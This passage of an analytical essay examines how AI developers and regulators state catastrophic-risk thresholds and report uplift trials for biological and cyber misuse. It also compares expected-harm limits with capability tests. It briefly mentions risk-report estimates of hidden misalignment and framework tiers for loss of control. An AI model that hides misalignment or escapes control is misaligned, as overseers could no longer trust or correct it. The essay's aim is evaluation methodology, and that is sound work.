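| Risk difference with interval | Uncertainty of the scores | Effect in original units, with a 95% interval | Yes |
| Relative risk | Not on the checklist | A standardised effect, such as an odds ratio | Yes, for yes-or-no outcomes |
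| Assumptions used to reach a population | The threat that the test relates to | Where the findings should not be applied | How far the findings apply |
| Measured or judged | How the evidence supports the conclusions, and notable disagreements | Planned and exploratory analyses, kept apart | Planned and exploratory analyses, kept apart |

Of the CONSORT rules, AI evaluators most need the one for yes-or-no outcomes, which is to report both an absolute and a relative effect. The AI trial guidelines are similar, but they allow a team to report a risk difference and an odds ratio without the relative risk.

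The guidelines also include a template sentence for stating a result. For Active Site's trial, it would read roughly: "Among novices doing laboratory tasks, access to mid-2025 AI changed the share who finished by −1.4 percentage points (−8.8 to +6.1), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks; any wider claim needs more evidence." The template is useful because claims that don't fit it are probably too broad. But it has no slot for the 6.6% baseline, so a reader couldn't tell whether a rise of 6 points would double people's chances or barely change them.

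One guideline seems wrong for safety tests. It sets the significance threshold for new claims about AI's effects at p < 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, to limit false alarms in a young field. A trial then needs about 1.7 times as many people, or 540 per group instead of 320 to detect a doubling from Active Site's baseline. A false alarm may well be the worse mistake when testing whether AI makes people more productive, but missing a real effect is probably worse when testing whether AI helps novices make viruses.

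STREAM covers benchmarks, with only preliminary guidance on uplift trials in an appendix, so it understandably lacks fields for risk. In it, McCaslin and colleagues do want companies to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and any risk form should include this item. Without such a statement, a company can see a risk difference of 4 points and then set the threshold for concern at 5.

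They also allow companies to omit details that could help an attacker, if an independent body sees the details and adds a statement to the report. Most of the risk form would not need this exception, because nobody could learn how to make a virus from a trial's success rate. Intelligence agencies' estimates of how many people want to try making one might need it.

### Wording a risk so that people understand it

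In 1995, British regulators warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of blood clots. The yearly risk had risen only from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000, but many women stopped taking the pill. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics*, by the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues, cites an estimate of 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the next year.

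Experiments show the same pattern. In a 2011 Cochrane review of 35 studies, Akl and colleagues found that people judged a benefit larger and more persuasive when they read it as a relative reduction rather than an absolute one. People understood the number needed to treat, the NNH's counterpart for benefits, less well than either. In a Danish survey by Kristiansen and colleagues, about 80% of people said they would accept a hypothetical treatment whether its number needed to treat was 10 or 400. Most of this research is about the benefits of medicine, so people may react somewhat differently to harms from AI, but there is no obvious reason they would find the arithmetic easier.

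The safest wording gives both risks with the same denominator: "In a year, 20 of every 100,000 non-users and 30 of every 100,000 users have a first psychotic episode." This shows that the risk is 50% higher for users but still small. The NNH of 10,000 is also correct, but it is easy to misread because a larger NNH means a smaller increase in risk.

Words without numbers are even harder to interpret. Headings in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) describe expected harm from known misalignment as "low" and various kinds of hidden misalignment as "somewhat unlikely", "unlikely" or "very unlikely". "Low" expected harm could describe a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster or a fairly likely nuisance. A company that isn't confident enough to give a single figure could at least say whether "low" means below 1% or below 0.01%.

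### The thresholds now in force

Companies use evaluations mainly to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's policy page, updated on December 2, 2026, lists the July version as current, and the newest version of Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* is from April 2026. The OpenAI wording in the table is from April 2025 and comes from a reprint by Anterola and colleagues.

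| Threshold | Wording | Could a population measure test it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use weapons that could be catastrophic | Partly: a risk difference in a trial, but "significantly" has no number |
| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit | Hardly: only hundreds of such experts exist |
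| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, compared with the tools of 2021 | Partly: a trial, but "meaningful" has no number |
| OpenAI High, cyber | "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks | No: a test of the model |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | Finds and exploits unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help | No: a test of the model |
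| Google, biological and cyber | Uplift that leads to "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Yes, with a risk model |
| Google, manipulation (exploratory) | Can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" where the stakes are high, with expected harm at severe scale | Partly: a persuasion trial, then a risk model |

Google's thresholds are the only ones that refer to expected harm, though they give no figure for it. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective. In April it added a lower level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks that could do significant but not severe harm.

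Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes close to a population measure in the column that recommends safeguards for the whole industry. Under that recommendation, a developer whose model crosses the first threshold should argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe. This is a claim about a relative risk or a risk difference, and the obvious next step is to specify which one and how large an increase is allowed.

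Legislators have been more specific about the harm. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both concern catastrophic risks, which Anterola and colleagues summarise as risks of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. In SB 53, the harm must come from a single incident, so an evaluator could estimate the yearly probability of such an incident with and without a model. But the definition refers only to a "foreseeable and material risk" and sets no maximum probability, so the estimate would not settle whether a model is acceptable.

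The single-incident rule also excludes most harm to ordinary users. If chatbots caused many suicides, for example, each would count as a separate incident. California can penalise a developer that breaks its own safety framework, but not one that exceeds a risk limit common to all companies. In its policy, Anthropic deliberately uses "catastrophic" in its ordinary sense rather than the statutory one, and it deals with the law in separate documents.

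Companies can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories commit to estimating the probability and severity of each systemic risk. The estimate can be a percentage range with a range of damage in euros, but it can also be a label such as "moderate", so a regulator who wanted numbers would have to require them. The code bases its risk tiers on what models can do, and including risk estimates in the tiers is optional. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a similar structure, with risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

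### Limits on harm or limits on capability

The argument for setting limits in expected harm is that harm is what people want to prevent. Koessler and colleagues argued this for misuse in 2024, and Anterola and colleagues build on their work. Expected harm also gives outsiders a common unit for comparing companies that word their thresholds differently. And it accounts for who can access a model, whereas under a capability threshold a model counts as equally dangerous whether a million strangers can use it or only the company's own staff. For a model at the level of Claude Mythos Preview, Anterola and colleagues estimate that keeping the extra cybercrime damage below $1 billion a year would require access controls that cut attackers' effective exposure to about 1.5% of what public access would give them.

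However, that 1.5% depends on a baseline whose interval spans a factor of ten, and the factors for different kinds of access are the team's own guesses. The total is also a yearly sum over many small crimes, while SB 53's $1 billion is for one incident, so comparing the two gives only an order of magnitude.

Capability thresholds are practical because companies can test them before release. The test records whether a model completes a simulated attack, and an outside laboratory can repeat the test without knowing anything about criminals' plans. For this reason, Anterola and colleagues propose a capability test as the trigger for cyber safeguards, even though they favour expected harm as the unit. A model would cross their lowest threshold if it completed the 32-step attack on a company network at a rate statistically distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget of 100 million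 tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

They describe what such a rule would have changed in April 2026, when GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both completed the attack in some attempts. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and added safeguards and a trusted-access programme. Mythos Preview succeeded more often, but no cyber threshold applied to it because Anthropic had dropped that category from its policy in February. A shared rule would have triggered safeguards for both models.

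A capability test still has statistical uncertainty. One lucky success could decide the result under the proposed rule, even though the rule uses the lower end of a confidence interval to prevent this. With the interval chosen, that lower end is above zero after just one success in ten attempts. Ten failures are also weak evidence, because they rule out only success rates above about 26%, yet the paper lists models with no successes in 10 attempts as succeeding less than 5% of the time. Success rates also keep rising with the computing budget, so a model that fails at 100 million tokens might succeed for an attacker who pays for more.

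Capability thresholds also require judgement. Anterola and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission in April that "many models already" passed its threshold for new biological weapons if the threshold was read literally. Anthropic rewrote that threshold in May. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High for biology without definitive evidence that it had reached that level. More recently, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that a new model had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities.

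Even a threshold with a number can be hard to apply. Anthropic's policy has one for AI that speeds up AI research. A company crosses it when it observes or expects "double the rate of progress" and automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. If a normal year brings a 9-fold gain, a year at double the rate brings an 81-fold gain. The threshold is a ratio of rates, much like a relative risk, and it has the usual problem with the comparator, since nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI's help.

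In November 2026, Anthropic announced in a stock-market filing that it had met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this decision on what it expects from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that Anthropic did not think that model had met the threshold but was uncertain. METR, which had access to private data, had already disagreed with the company about the threshold. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's July models might have crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

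A sensible compromise is to use a risk model to choose the capability threshold and then test for the capability, an approach Anterola and colleagues take from Koessler and colleagues. For example, in Righetti's figures for science graduates, each percentage point that AI adds to the share who can make a virus raises the yearly chance of an epidemic by about 0.03 percentage points. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is roughly 780 expected deaths a year. A government that accepted at most 1,000 extra deaths a year from this group would therefore have to set the limit at an increase of about 1.3 percentage points in a trial, assuming the trial's risk difference also holds outside the trial.

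If a tenth as many graduates would try as Righetti thinks, the limit becomes 13 points, and if ten times as many would, it becomes 0.13. A study would need nearly 6,000 people in each group to rule out a rise of even 1.3 points. A government can use this calculation to justify its threshold, which it can't do with phrases like "meaningful assistance", but the threshold will still be imprecise.

The government would also have to decide who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the limit is 5 percentage points, which lies inside Active Site's interval. The trial then doesn't establish whether AI exceeds the limit. The company could release the model without safeguards if they are required only after proof of danger, but not if they are required until there is proof of safety. To exclude a 5-point rise when AI has no effect, a trial would need about 390 people in each group, five times as many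 as Active Site had. OpenAI's handling of GPT-5 put the burden on proving safety, which is right when the harm could be an epidemic. But this gives companies a reason to pay for larger trials only if a good result would let them relax their safeguards.

For harms among ordinary users, limits on harm are more practical, because health agencies can count cases after release and companies can change the product. But the limit has to be one that someone can check. If the baseline is 20 first psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, a study would need more than 3 billion users and as many non-users to detect one extra case per million users a year. A limit of 5 extra cases per 100,000 would need about 1.4 million people in each group, which national health records could supply if they recorded who uses AI.
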